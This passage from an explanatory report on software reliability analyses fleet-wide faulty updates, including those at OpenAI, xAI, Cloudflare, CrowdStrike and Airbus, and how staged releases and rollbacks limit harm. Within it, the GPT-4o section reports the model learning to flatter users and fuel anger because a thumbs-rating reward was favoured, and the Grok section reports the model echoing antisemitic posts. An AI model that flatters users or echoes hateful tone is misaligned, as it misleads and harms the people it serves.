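Not every study finds that strong models fail together. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best models in the test, had a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks, while those of the weaker models averaged 0.90. The correlation evidently depends on the task and on how researchers score the errors. A company that wants a second model as a safeguard would have to measure how often the two models make the same mistakes on its own work,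 since models from different developers can still fail together.

### What different software would do for a fleet

Voting requires every machine to run several programs. A simpler use of diversity is to divide the fleet, so that a third of the robots run one program, a third another, and so on. Assume the worst case, in which all units with the same version fail together. If r is the correlation between versions and k the number of versions, the variance becomes

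Var(S) = N²p(1 − p)[1 + (k − 1)r] / k

For the fleet of 3,000 with p = 0.001, the standard deviations are:

| Versions | Independent versions (r = 0) | As correlated as the three strong judges (r = 0.56) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 95 |
| 2 | 67 | 84 |
| 3 | 55 | 80 |
| 10 | 30 | 74 |

The expected number of failures stays at 3 in every case. With two independent versions, a failure usually stops 1,500 units instead of 3,000, but such failures happen about twice as often. Two versions are therefore better if the other half of the fleet can take over the work. At r = 0.56, even ten versions reduce the standard deviation by less than a quarter. The 0.56 value comes from judging text, so a robot maker would have to measure its own.

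### The cost of keeping several versions

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) estimates that creating N independent versions of a program costs around N times as much as creating one, and notes that AI has greatly reduced the cost of writing them. Each version still needs its own corrections and its own tests on real roads or in real hospitals.

Suppose a fault causes one failure per 10,000 unit-days, and engineers need 50 days to correct it after the first failure. In a fleet of 3,000 units running the same software, it causes about 16 failures, the first one and 15 more during the correction. If the fleet is split evenly between two versions, each with its own fault of this kind, each fault causes about 8.5 failures, for a total of 17. But if the same engineers have to maintain both versions and each correction takes 100 days, the total is 32. Splitting the fleet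 then doubles the number of failures, although it makes simultaneous failures less likely.

When a fault comes from the specification, engineers may have to correct it separately in every version. Yin and colleagues measured error rates of 14.8% to 24.4% for fixes to operating systems. At those rates, the chance that at least one of two independent fixes is bad is between 27% and 43%.

Knight and Leveson expected that cost would limit duplication to the functions that could do the most damage. They mention the Airbus A310, which used two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings. If the two disagreed for more than a set time, the system disconnected and the crew relied on backup procedures. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when two programs gave different results. A pair of programs like this doesn't need a majority vote, but it does need a safe state to fall back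 on. A train can usually wait at a red signal, but a fleet of robotaxis that stopped at every disagreement could have made the San Francisco traffic jams worse.

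## Faulty updates that reached a whole fleet

Keeping several independent versions of a program is expensive, so most companies run one version everywhere. A faulty update may therefore reach every unit before anyone notices the fault. Between July 2024 and November 2025, this happened to computers running CrowdStrike's security software, ChatGPT, xAI's chatbot Grok, the internet company Cloudflare's network, and thousands of Airbus airliners.

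### Model weights: the flattering GPT-4o

In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI says its engineers often test many small training changes separately, then combine them into one model and test that. The April 2025 update combined new ways of using people's feedback, the system's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data.

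The new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could do harm because adding one signal reduces the relative influence of the others. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up a share w of the total, the scores are

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

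Training favours the flattering answer once w is more than a third. These numbers are invented, but they show how a modest shift between two reasonable signals can change which answer is favoured. OpenAI also found that stored memories of a user sometimes made the flattery worse.

The combined model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, which covered mathematics, programming, conversation and personality. OpenAI also compared the new model with the old one in an A/B test with a small number of users. It judged the models partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating it had used in training. A model that had learned to earn approval by flattery would therefore do well in the test. OpenAI later conceded that the test lacked the right signals.

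The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, but flattery can also harm people who mean well. The expert testers who had doubts about the model did not identify flattery as the problem, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI gave favourable metrics more weight than the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

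OpenAI did not say how many of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users talked to the new version. It released the model over 24 and 25 April, and the model was in full use for about three days before the rollback began, so the number was probably in the hundreds of millions. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it prominently, so most users had no reason to look for a difference.

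OpenAI noticed the problem over the weekend from users' feedback and its own monitoring. The old weights were ready to use, but the rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The rollback couldn't undo the effects of conversations that had already happened. OpenAI said that the model had fuelled anger as well as flattering users, and that the company had not fully recognised how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

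### A system prompt: Grok

Users of the social network X can get a public reply from Grok by mentioning its account in a post. xAI's *groks instructies*, a repost of the company's statement, explains how those replies became antisemitic in July 2025. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed code that runs before a post reaches the model. The change unexpectedly added instructions that the company had already retired. The model did not change, and xAI said that no other service using its models was affected.

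xAI's engineers removed lines from Grok's instructions, compared the results, and blamed three of the instructions. One said that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two told it to reflect the tone of the original post and to reply engagingly, like a human. In a hateful conversation, these instructions led the model to continue the hatred instead of refusing to join in. People who noticed could then provoke more such replies on purpose, and xAI said it shut off the account's replies because of "increased abusive usage".

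Before connecting a new model to the account, xAI tests the model alone and then with the system prompt, using a range of simulated X users. xAI did not say in its statement whether the code change of 7 July went through these tests. The tests it described are for new models and prompts, so a code change that altered the prompt as a side effect could easily have bypassed them. xAI later added more pre-release checks.

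xAI staff saw the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled the account's replies at 3:13 p.m., at least three hours later and 16 hours after the change. The company then deleted the instructions and retested the system on imitations of the posts that had triggered the bad replies. It did not publish how many replies were affected.

The statement may leave out part of the cause. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had already changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative, *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*,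 2025). The two explanations could both be true. The instructions may have brought out material that the model had learned in training. If so, deleting them stopped the replies but left the material in the weights.

Less obvious faults can last longer. The length limit and the forgetfulness bug in Anthropic's AI agent Claude Code each lasted for days in spring 2026. When an assistant becomes slightly less capable, each user can mistake the change for an unlucky session, whereas anyone who saw Grok praise Hitler could tell that something was wrong.

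### A data file: Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries and protects the traffic of many websites. It uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or a bot (an automated program). The model depends on a file that lists the features, or traits of a request, that it takes into account. Bots change their tactics quickly, so Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to its entire network. On 18 November 2025, one of these files stopped much of the company's traffic (Cloudflare, 2025).

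At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions in the database that supplied the list of features. Nobody had edited the file or the model. The program that compiled the list queried the columns of a table without specifying which part of the database to search. This had worked while the program had access to only one part. The change gave it access to a second, so the query returned many entries twice.

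Cloudflare's servers set aside memory for at most 200 features, and the model normally used about 60. The new file had more than 200, and the newer version of the company's traffic software crashed because it did not handle the resulting error. Visitors saw an error page instead of the website. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size but does not explain how that exceeded the limit, since 60 features would have to more than triple to do so.

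The report does not mention any test of a finished file before it went out. Cloudflare evidently trusted these files because its own systems made them, and it now plans to check them as strictly as files from customers.

Cloudflare was changing the database gradually, which would normally limit the harm from a mistake, but every file the database produced went to the whole network. Every five minutes, the network could receive either a good file from an unchanged part of the database or a bad one from a changed part, so it failed, recovered and failed again. Engineers thought this looked like an attack. The company's status page ran on other companies' equipment but happened to go down at about the same time, which made an attack seem more likely.

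An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors in the report's timeline. The engineers became confident that the file was responsible at 13:37. They stopped producing new files at 14:24, after seeing the service recover with an old one, and sent the old file to the whole network at 14:30. Most traffic recovered, but the last services were not back to normal until 17:06. Some of the delay occurred because a backlog of customers trying to log in during the recovery overwhelmed the company's control panel.

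The outage was also a small demonstration of software diversity. Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one, and the bad file harmed the two versions in different ways. The old version kept running but rated every request as though it came from a bot. Customers who blocked suspected bots therefore turned away many real visitors, while those who did not use the ratings noticed nothing. At 13:05 engineers reduced the damage by moving two services back to the old version.

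Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019. It had another on 5 December, less than three weeks later, according to ThousandEyes (2025).

### A data file: CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describes two kinds of update to Falcon, the company's program that watches computers for signs of an attack. The first kind is a new version of the program, which goes to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The second kind is a small data file that describes new attack techniques to look for. In July 2024 CrowdStrike released these files without such stages so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. The company stresses that the files are separate from the AI models that Falcon also contains.

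At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a data file for its Falcon security software that made Windows computers crash. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the format for this type of file, which had 21 fields, and Falcon, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The new file was the first to need the 21st value. When Falcon tried to read that value, it read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

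The miscount had been on customers' computers since Falcon version 7.11 became generally available on 28 February, 142 days earlier. Four earlier releases of this type had worked because their 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so Falcon never had to look up the missing value. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases also had a wildcard in that field. A separate program checked each file before release, but it was designed on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values, so the faulty file passed. CrowdStrike had tested the format on real systems in March but did not repeat that test for each new file. Installing the July file on one Windows computer with a current version of Falcon would almost certainly have revealed the fault.

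CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. By then it had put more than 8 million Windows systems into a loop of crashes and restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Microsoft estimated 8.5 million, an average of about 109,000 for each minute the file was available. The file did not affect Macs, Linux computers, or Windows computers that were switched off during those 78 minutes.

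Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had crashed. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so many computers crashed again before they could download the corrected file. CrowdStrike advised customers to connect each computer by cable and restart it, because a wired connection starts sooner than Wi-Fi and the correction might arrive in time. If this failed, somebody had to delete the faulty file by hand, which could require a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. Repairing 8 million computers at 15 minutes each would take 2 million hours of work. Meanwhile, criminals distributed harmful programs disguised as repair tools.

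CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July. It reported that the number of its Windows installations online was more than 97% of the pre-update level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. These figures include computers that had never crashed, so they overstate the share of crashed computers that had been repaired. If a third of all installations had crashed, for example, 97% online would mean that about 9% of the crashed computers were still offline. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the 29 July figure was close to normal.

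### Flight-control software: the Airbus A320

The Airbus case involved conventional code rather than AI. The code was in the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move control surfaces on an airliner's wings and tail.

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet in clear weather and smooth air. It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries and the crew diverted to Tampa, according to the account by US investigators at the NTSB in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The autopilot stayed on and corrected the aircraft after four or five seconds. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigators, adds that the incident probably happened while control was passing from one elevator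 aileron computer (ELAC) to another. In a fault report quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, JetBlue identified the second ELAC as the cause, and the airline replaced it.

Airbus found that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104, and told airlines so in *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* on 28 November 2025. In the worst case, the elevators, which control the aircraft's pitch, could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure. Earlier software on the same computers was not vulnerable, nor was any software on another type of ELAC.

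Radiation can change single bits in a computer's memory. Safety engineers discussed why a different program on the same hardware would make this more dangerous in a mailing-list thread, *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*. One suggested that a condition in the new code might be more sensitive to a changed bit than anything in the earlier versions. Another possibility is that the old code contained a check that the new code lacked. One participant was astonished that the developers of such a critical system had "got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong".

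Investigators have not confirmed Airbus's explanation. In January 2026 the NTSB said only that Airbus had identified the software's design as a possible contributing factor, and that the investigation was continuing. In July, EASA, the European aviation regulator, still called a malfunction of the computer a "possible contributing factor" (*Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*, 2026). Three passengers have sued JetBlue, Airbus and the computer's maker, Thales, alleging that JetBlue knew of a recurring autopilot problem involving the ELACs (AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*). If the passengers are right, something particular to that aircraft or its maintenance may also have contributed.

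L104 spread much more slowly than the other faulty updates. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) listed it as new in February 2024, about 20 months before the JetBlue incident. AeroMorning points out the paradox that Airbus had designed L104 as an improvement.

Slow release did not reveal the fault because the fault was so rare. If the number of aircraft with L104 rose steadily to 6,000 over 600 days, they had accumulated about 1.8 million aircraft-days before the first known incident. At that rate, a trial on 100 aircraft would have taken about 50 years to produce one incident. A single event gives only a rough estimate of the rate, but even if the fault were ten times as common, the trial would have taken about five years. Better tests of how L104 responded to corrupted data might have been more likely to find it.

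### Returning thousands of aircraft to the old version

Airbus issued its alert 29 days after the incident. If 6,000 aircraft had L104 throughout that time, their exposure totaled about 174,000 aircraft-days, slightly more than that of Waymo's cars with the school bus fault. The correction was then very fast. Regulators in Europe and the United States ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, except for short flights without passengers to a maintenance base.

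On most aircraft, mechanics could load the previous version, L103+. Airbus estimated that this would take three hours per aircraft, while American Airlines expected about two hours for many of its own (Castanet's *Airlines adopt software fix for Airbus A320*). Some older aircraft could not load software in this way, so mechanics had to replace both computers. The order did not ground the whole type, because A320s with the right equipment could keep flying (ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*, 2025).

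Some airlines had far more aircraft to change than others. American Airlines had identified about 340 of its 480 A320-family aircraft as needing the change, though it expected the true number to be lower. Delta expected fewer than 50, and United and Hawaiian had none. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the US regulator's version of the order, estimates that about 550 of the 2,007 US aircraft it covers might need work. Nobody had planned these differences in equipment to guard against a shared fault, but they kept many aircraft available on a busy holiday weekend.

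By 1 December, three days after the alert, Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the modification. The airlines could work so quickly because they already had mechanics at their bases, a legal reason not to delay, and a previous version that regulators accepted, so they did not have to wait for Airbus to write and certify a repair. But returning to L103+ removed whatever L104 had improved. EASA's directive of July 2026 also required changes to the flight manual, and it allows later versions other than L104.

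Airlines can keep a faulty update from reaching a whole fleet by declining to install it. Ostrower (2026) reports in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* that many bugs had led American airlines to avoid updating the aircraft's flight management software. CBS News reports in *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* that the FAA has been investigating one fault that could disconnect the automated flight guidance during an aborted landing. This software is not AI either. An airline that declines an update also forgoes its improvements, as does a developer who pins an application to an old AI model. Most ChatGPT users could not decline the update in April 2025, nor could CrowdStrike's customers decline updates to data files.

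### Time to spread and time to undo

The five updates differ more in how long they took to undo than in how well the companies had tested them.

| Update | Time to spread | Time to recognise the problem | Time to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About two days | About two days after the release was complete | About 24 hours for the rollback |
| Grok | Not published | By the next morning | Replies off 16 hours after the change |
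| Cloudflare | Minutes for each new file | 3 minutes to detect, about two hours to identify the file | 53 minutes for most traffic, then over two and a half hours for the rest |
| CrowdStrike | 78 minutes at most | Within the same 78 minutes | Nearly 11 days until about 99% of installations were online |
| Airbus L104 | Up to 21 months | 29 days after the first known incident | Three days for all but fewer than 100 aircraft |

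CrowdStrike's recovery took about 200 times as long as the release, while Airbus and the airlines took three days to reverse a faulty update that had spread over many months. The difference was mainly due to whether the affected machines could still receive a correction. OpenAI, xAI and Cloudflare still controlled their own servers. A320s could still receive software on the ground, where mechanics could reach them. CrowdStrike's update had disabled the computers that needed the correction, and they were spread among thousands of customers.

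If CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file even sooner, it would have spared the computers that had not yet received it but done little for the others. Suppose the crashes were spread evenly over the 78 minutes before the withdrawal. If every computer had recovered as soon as the company withdrew the file, the average downtime would have been 39 minutes. If repairs by hand raised that average to a full day, about 97% of the downtime came after the withdrawal.

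A faulty update to a robot may or may not leave it able to receive a correction over the network. Waymo's faulty release of August 2025 left the cars running and connected, so the company could correct them over the air. If an update stopped a robot's computer from starting or disabled its network connection, a technician would have to visit each robot, unless it could restore its old software by itself. A manufacturer with 3,000 such robots in private homes and 20 technicians, each able to visit five homes a day, would need 30 days to repair them all, even if it had the corrected software within an hour.

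## Releasing updates in stages and rolling them back

In a staged release, a manufacturer sends an update to growing shares of its fleet and checks the results between steps. The small first share is called the canary group. If a manufacturer with 3,000 household robots finds a fault after updating a canary group of 30, it has only those 30 to repair, and 20 technicians can visit them all in a day. A canary group could have let CrowdStrike stop sending out its faulty July 2024 file after a single crash, but Airbus would have been very unlikely to find the flaw in the A320's software this way, because it caused failures much more rarely.

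### From offline tests to the whole fleet

Engineers first test an update offline, on machines that no customer depends on. These tests catch only the problems that somebody thought to test for. CrowdStrike's tests missed a fault because every test case had a wildcard in the 21st field. The company has since added tests that put a specific value in each field of every format it uses.

The next step is to run the new version without letting it act. In a car, the old and new software receive the same camera and radar data, but only the old software controls the car. Engineers call this shadow mode, and they study the moments when the two versions disagree. The whole fleet can take part without extra danger on the road. But shadow mode can't show what would have happened if the new software had been in control after a disagreement. If the new software would have braked but the old software drove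 on, the car records only the traffic around a car that didn't brake.

Chatbot developers can do something similar with old conversations. In OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, a new model answers requests from past conversations before its release, and researchers count how often it misbehaves. OpenAI tried this on four GPT-5 series models with about 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at any data from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on deliberately difficult prompts. These figures cover only kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency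 changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

OpenAI still recommends targeted tests for rare but severe behaviour, because a sample of ordinary conversations may contain no example of it. Like shadow mode, the method can't show how a user would respond to the new model over many turns, because the old conversation contains only the user's replies to the old model.

After these tests, the new version goes live for a few users. Cloudflare (2026) runs new software on its own employees' traffic first, then on traffic from a growing percentage of customers, starting with those who use the service free. Each team must specify in advance which measurements count as success or failure, how the release will spread, and what to do if it fails.

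The measurements serve as health checks. In one example from *Scaling with safety*, by Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues, no more than 0.1% of requests over ten minutes may end in a server error. Depending on the results, Cloudflare's release system continues the release, pauses it so that people can investigate, or automatically restores the old version. The company tests the checks on stored measurements from past incidents to see how soon the system would have reacted.

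Adding checks helps the system catch more bad releases, but it also causes more false alarms. If a release has to pass 50 independent checks and each has a 1% chance of failing a good release, the system will stop about 39% of good releases (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Engineers who see that many false alarms may start to override the checks.

If the canary group shows no problems, the company releases the update to a larger group, often called a ring, and then to the next. It waits after each release to collect more measurements, because some faults take time to appear.

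### What a canary group can detect

Let p be the chance that a fault appears in one trial, such as a mile of driving or an answer to a request. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing the fault at least once in n trials is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For this to reach 95%, (1 − p)^n has to fall to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. A fault that appears once per million miles therefore takes about 3 million miles to find. Waymo's fleet was driving 2 million miles a week in late 2025, according to the NHTSA figure that NPR reported. A canary group with 5% of that mileage would need 30 weeks, and the whole fleet a week and a half.

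| Fault appears once per | Miles for 95% confidence | 5% group | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 3,000 | 5 hours | 15 minutes |
| 10,000 miles | 30,000 | 2 days | 2.5 hours |
| 100,000 miles | 300,000 | 3 weeks | 1 day |
| 1 million miles | 3 million | 30 weeks | 1.5 weeks |
| 10 million miles | 30 million | Almost 6 years | 15 weeks |

Waymo's school bus fault led to roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. If the company had first run the software on 5% of its fleet and relied on citations to reveal the fault, it would have needed about 36 weeks to be reasonably sure of getting one. Its own monitoring would have caught some violations that nobody cited, but a trial of a week or two would probably have found nothing.

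A smaller canary group reduces the number of failures after the first. The first failure still comes after a million miles on average, whether five cars drive them or 3,000. If engineers then need eight weeks to remove the fault, and the cars keep driving with it, the whole fleet will have about 16 more failures and the 5% group about one.

One failure is also enough only if the old version never failed in the same way. Otherwise engineers have to notice a rise in the rate, as Waymo's did with the school buses. Suppose the old version fails once per million miles and the new one twice. Over a distance in which the old version would fail λ times on average, the new one fails 2λ times, with standard deviations of √λ and √(2λ). To keep the risks of a false alarm and of a missed fault both at 5%, the gap between the averages has to be at least

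λ = 1.645 × [√λ + √(2λ)]

which gives a λ of about 16. The canary group would have to drive 16 million miles instead of 3 million, which would take a 5% group about three years.

The calculation also assumes that the canary group operates in the same conditions as the rest of the fleet. Three million miles in dry weather reveal little about how the cars handle floods. If a fault appears only during citywide power cuts, which happen every 14 months on average, engineers have to wait 42 months for a 95% chance of seeing one, however many cars they test in that city.

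Chatbots provide far more trials than cars do. If a chatbot answers 100 million requests a day, a canary group that receives 0.1% of them produces 100,000 answers a day, enough to include a fault that affects one answer in 33,000. But somebody has to recognise the fault, and if reviewers notice only one bad answer in 100, they need 100 times as many trials. OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o in April 2025 certainly contained flattering answers, but many of the users who received them liked them.

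### Faults that staging misses

Staging works best for faults that appear soon and often, and that change something the company measures. In January 2026 Cloudflare released a new version of its public service for looking up internet addresses, and the release reached 90% of its servers in about 18 hours. The company declared an incident 39 minutes later. Neuteboom (2026), in *What came first*, traces the fault to a change meant to save memory, which altered the order of entries in some answers. Most software that received the answers did not depend on the order, but a common Linux function treated the reordered answers as empty, and three models of Cisco network switch restarted repeatedly.

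The change had been in Cloudflare's test environment for four weeks, but no test checked the order, because the 1987 standard was ambiguous about whether it mattered. Cloudflare's servers worked as their programmers intended while other people's machines failed, so a count of server errors would probably have looked normal.

A company's own staff can be an unrepresentative canary group. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a bug that made Claude Code forgetful, and two unrelated experiments hid it from employees who might have caught it. One was an internal test of a different way of handling messages. The other changed how the program displayed its reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. Anthropic now wants more employees to use exactly the version that customers get.

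A fault can also pass a canary test and then become serious because of a later change. In August 2025 Anthropic had canary groups and quality tests, but neither caught the Sonnet 4 routing error while it was still rare, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The load-balancing change then made the error far more common, and about 30% of people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. In response, Anthropic planned to run its quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, as well as before each release.

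Data files need to be released in stages too, even when the program that reads them already was. CrowdStrike had released the program containing its miscount in stages, but that couldn't test the program on a data file that didn't exist yet.

### Sending a hotfix at once or in stages

Every day that a good hotfix spends in a canary group is another day with the old fault for the rest of the fleet. The two risks compare in the same way as for a regulator's review, which also delays the fix. Count the harm that the old fault does to one machine in one day as 1. Suppose the hotfix has a probability q of containing a new fault, which does r times as much harm per day and takes D days to undo. Sending the hotfix to every machine at once then causes an expected harm of q × r × D per machine. If a canary group that tries the hotfix for T days reveals a bad one with probability c, staging is better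 if

c × q × r × D > T

This leaves out the harm within the canary group and the time needed to write a second hotfix. The group's chance of catching a fault depends on how long it runs and on how often the fault appears. Take two faults that engineers might fear in a hotfix for a fleet like Waymo's, with invented probabilities and a 5% canary group:

| | Cars no longer start | New fault as bad as the old one, seen once per million miles |
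|---|---|---|
| Probability (q) | 1% | 20% |
| Relative harm (r) | 1,000 | 1 |
| Days to undo (D) | 10 | 50 |
| Expected harm if sent at once | 100 | 10 |
| Chance of catching it (c) | Nearly 100% within an hour | 1.4% per day |
| Harm avoided by waiting | About 100 for one hour | 0.14 per day |
| Cost of waiting | 0.04 for one hour | 1 per day |

An hour in a canary group is clearly worthwhile because it can reveal the first fault. Waiting longer to look for the second does more harm than it prevents, unless the new fault would be at least seven times as bad as the old one. It is therefore sensible to limit the first stage of an urgent hotfix to about an hour, then release it quickly to everyone. An ordinary update can go more slowly, because a delay only postpones its improvements.

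If a restriction prevents 90% of the harm from the old fault, each day of waiting adds 0.1 units of harm instead of 1, and even the search for the rare fault becomes slightly worthwhile.

Cloudflare skipped the first stage on 5 December 2025. Attackers were about to exploit a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, and the company hurried to protect its customers. It changed the configuration of a security tool across its network within seconds. For about 25 minutes, the change stopped traffic to 28% of the applications that use Cloudflare, according to the company. The fault appeared so quickly that a few minutes in a canary group would probably have revealed it.

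Techstrong.it reports that CrowdStrike used to release 10 to 12 data files a day, most of them to all customers simultaneously. That is about 4,000 a year, and nearly all were harmless. Suppose one file in 10,000 crashes computers for a day, and an hour in a canary group always reveals the fault. Staging delays every file by an hour, so it is worthwhile if a day with a crashed computer is more than about 400 times as bad as a day without the newest file. A crash is surely that much worse for most hospitals and airlines, since the older files still protect them against most attacks. It may not be for a customer facing the attack that the new file describes.

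### When a rollback fails

A canary group limits the damage from a bad update only if the company can then undo the update. The simplest obstacle is that the machine may no longer start or connect, as happened with the computers that CrowdStrike's file crashed. Robot makers can prepare for this by keeping two copies of the software in separate parts of the robot's storage. The update replaces the copy not in use, and the robot restarts using the new copy. If the new copy doesn't confirm within a few minutes that it is working, a small, rarely changed program switches back to the old one. This method works without a network, but it needs more storage and doesn't work if the update damages the small program.

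Stored data can be harder to restore than software. An update may convert a robot's maps or its record of a household into a new format that the old software can't read. Engineers can avoid this by first releasing a version that reads both formats but still writes the old one, and switching to the new format only when they no longer expect to roll back.

An update can also delete data. On 20 February 2026, Cloudflare introduced an automatic task to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the task's request to the database left one value blank, so the database returned every customer's blocks and the task began removing them all. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, by which time about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks were offline.

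Stopping the task did not restore the address blocks it had removed. Some customers could restore their own blocks by changing a setting. For about 300 blocks, the task had also deleted the settings that linked them to Cloudflare's services, and engineers had to resend those settings to every server. They finished more than four hours after stopping the task. Cloudflare now plans to release copies of its address data in stages, as it does with software, so that it can return to an earlier copy almost immediately.

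Rolling back an update can restore a fault in the old version. If Waymo had found a serious problem in its November 2025 hotfix, a rollback would have brought back the school bus fault. Old versions can also contain protections that nobody fully understands. In December 2024 Anthropic added a workaround for a bug that occasionally dropped the most likely next word from Claude's answers. In August 2025 its engineers fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper bug in the software that prepares the model for Google's chips. Rolling back was safe because the old code still had the workaround. A team that had kept only the individual corrections, and not complete earlier versions, would have found it harder to return to a working state.

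Finally, a rollback may not work on all hardware. A robot with a new type of camera may be unable to run software that predates the camera, and some older A320s could not load the previous flight software without new computers. A company with several kinds of hardware needs at least one unit of each in its canary group, and has to test both the update and the rollback on each.

Even a successful rollback takes time. Neuteboom's timeline shows that Cloudflare needed 88 minutes to withdraw the January release, although its engineers had the old version ready and fully controlled the servers.

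### What CrowdStrike changed

Five days after the crash of July 2024, CrowdStrike promised in its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) to release its data files in stages. Vice president Adam Meyers told a US House subcommittee, in testimony quoted by SecurityWeek, that the files now go out "gradually across increasing rings of deployment". CrowdStrike says each file must first pass a canary test, then moves from ring to ring with a waiting period in each. The company also corrected the miscount and made Falcon check the list's length before reading from it.

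CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes two further protections. Falcon can now detect when a computer is crashing repeatedly and automatically switch it to a safe mode, which addresses the slowest part of the 2024 recovery. Customers can also set different schedules for test machines, ordinary workstations and critical systems, or keep a computer on one version of the data files. A hospital could therefore update its office computers before those in its operating theatres.

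CrowdStrike gives no figures on how many bad files the rings have stopped or how often the safe mode has worked. A few years without another disaster would be only weak evidence that these measures work, because the company had released thousands of files before July 2024 without one on that scale. It could provide better evidence by publishing how many releases it has halted, the ring at which it halted each one, and how many computers each had reached.

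### What Cloudflare changed

Before its outages of November and December 2025, Cloudflare released software in stages but sent configuration changes to its whole network in seconds. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (May 2026) reports that most internal configuration changes now go through the same stages, health checks and automatic rollback as software. If a server receives a file it can't read, it should keep using the last good one. If it has none, it should let traffic through without the feature that needs the file, when that is safer than stopping.

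The company also divided some services into separate copies for different groups of customers. One of these services runs customers' own programs, and its free users get each change first. During one week that spring, Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of this service, often before earlier ones had finished. Staged updates can still be frequent, but overlapping releases can make it harder to identify which one caused a fault.

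Other changes should speed up recovery. During the outages, Cloudflare's own security systems blocked some engineers from tools they needed. The company created backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using it in April 2026.

Cloudflare says its system would now stop the faulty November 2025 file after it had affected only a small percentage of traffic. This is plausible because the fault crashed servers almost immediately, but Cloudflare is predicting how its system would handle a fault it already knows about.

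The February outage is mixed evidence, partly because it happened before the work was complete. The faulty task was part of the reforms, since it replaced a risky manual job. It took only a quarter of the customers' address blocks offline because it worked through them gradually. At that pace, it would have taken them all offline in a little over three hours. A person stopped it rather than an automatic check. Cloudflare has since planned a circuit breaker to halt any process that withdraws addresses too fast.

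Cloudflare had two more limited incidents in June 2026, after it had finished the programme. Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026) describes a hardware failure in Dallas that caused errors for 20 minutes, and a fault in the security certificates of some websites. The hardware failure has little bearing on staged releases. The certificate fault is more relevant, because Cloudflare had resolved the same kind of problem on 3 June, but the correction evidently did not prevent it from recurring on 5 June.

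### What the chatbot developers changed

OpenAI had released the flattering GPT-4o despite its expert testers' doubts. It therefore promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and users in a trial liked the model. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned, in some cases, an extra trial stage with volunteer users.

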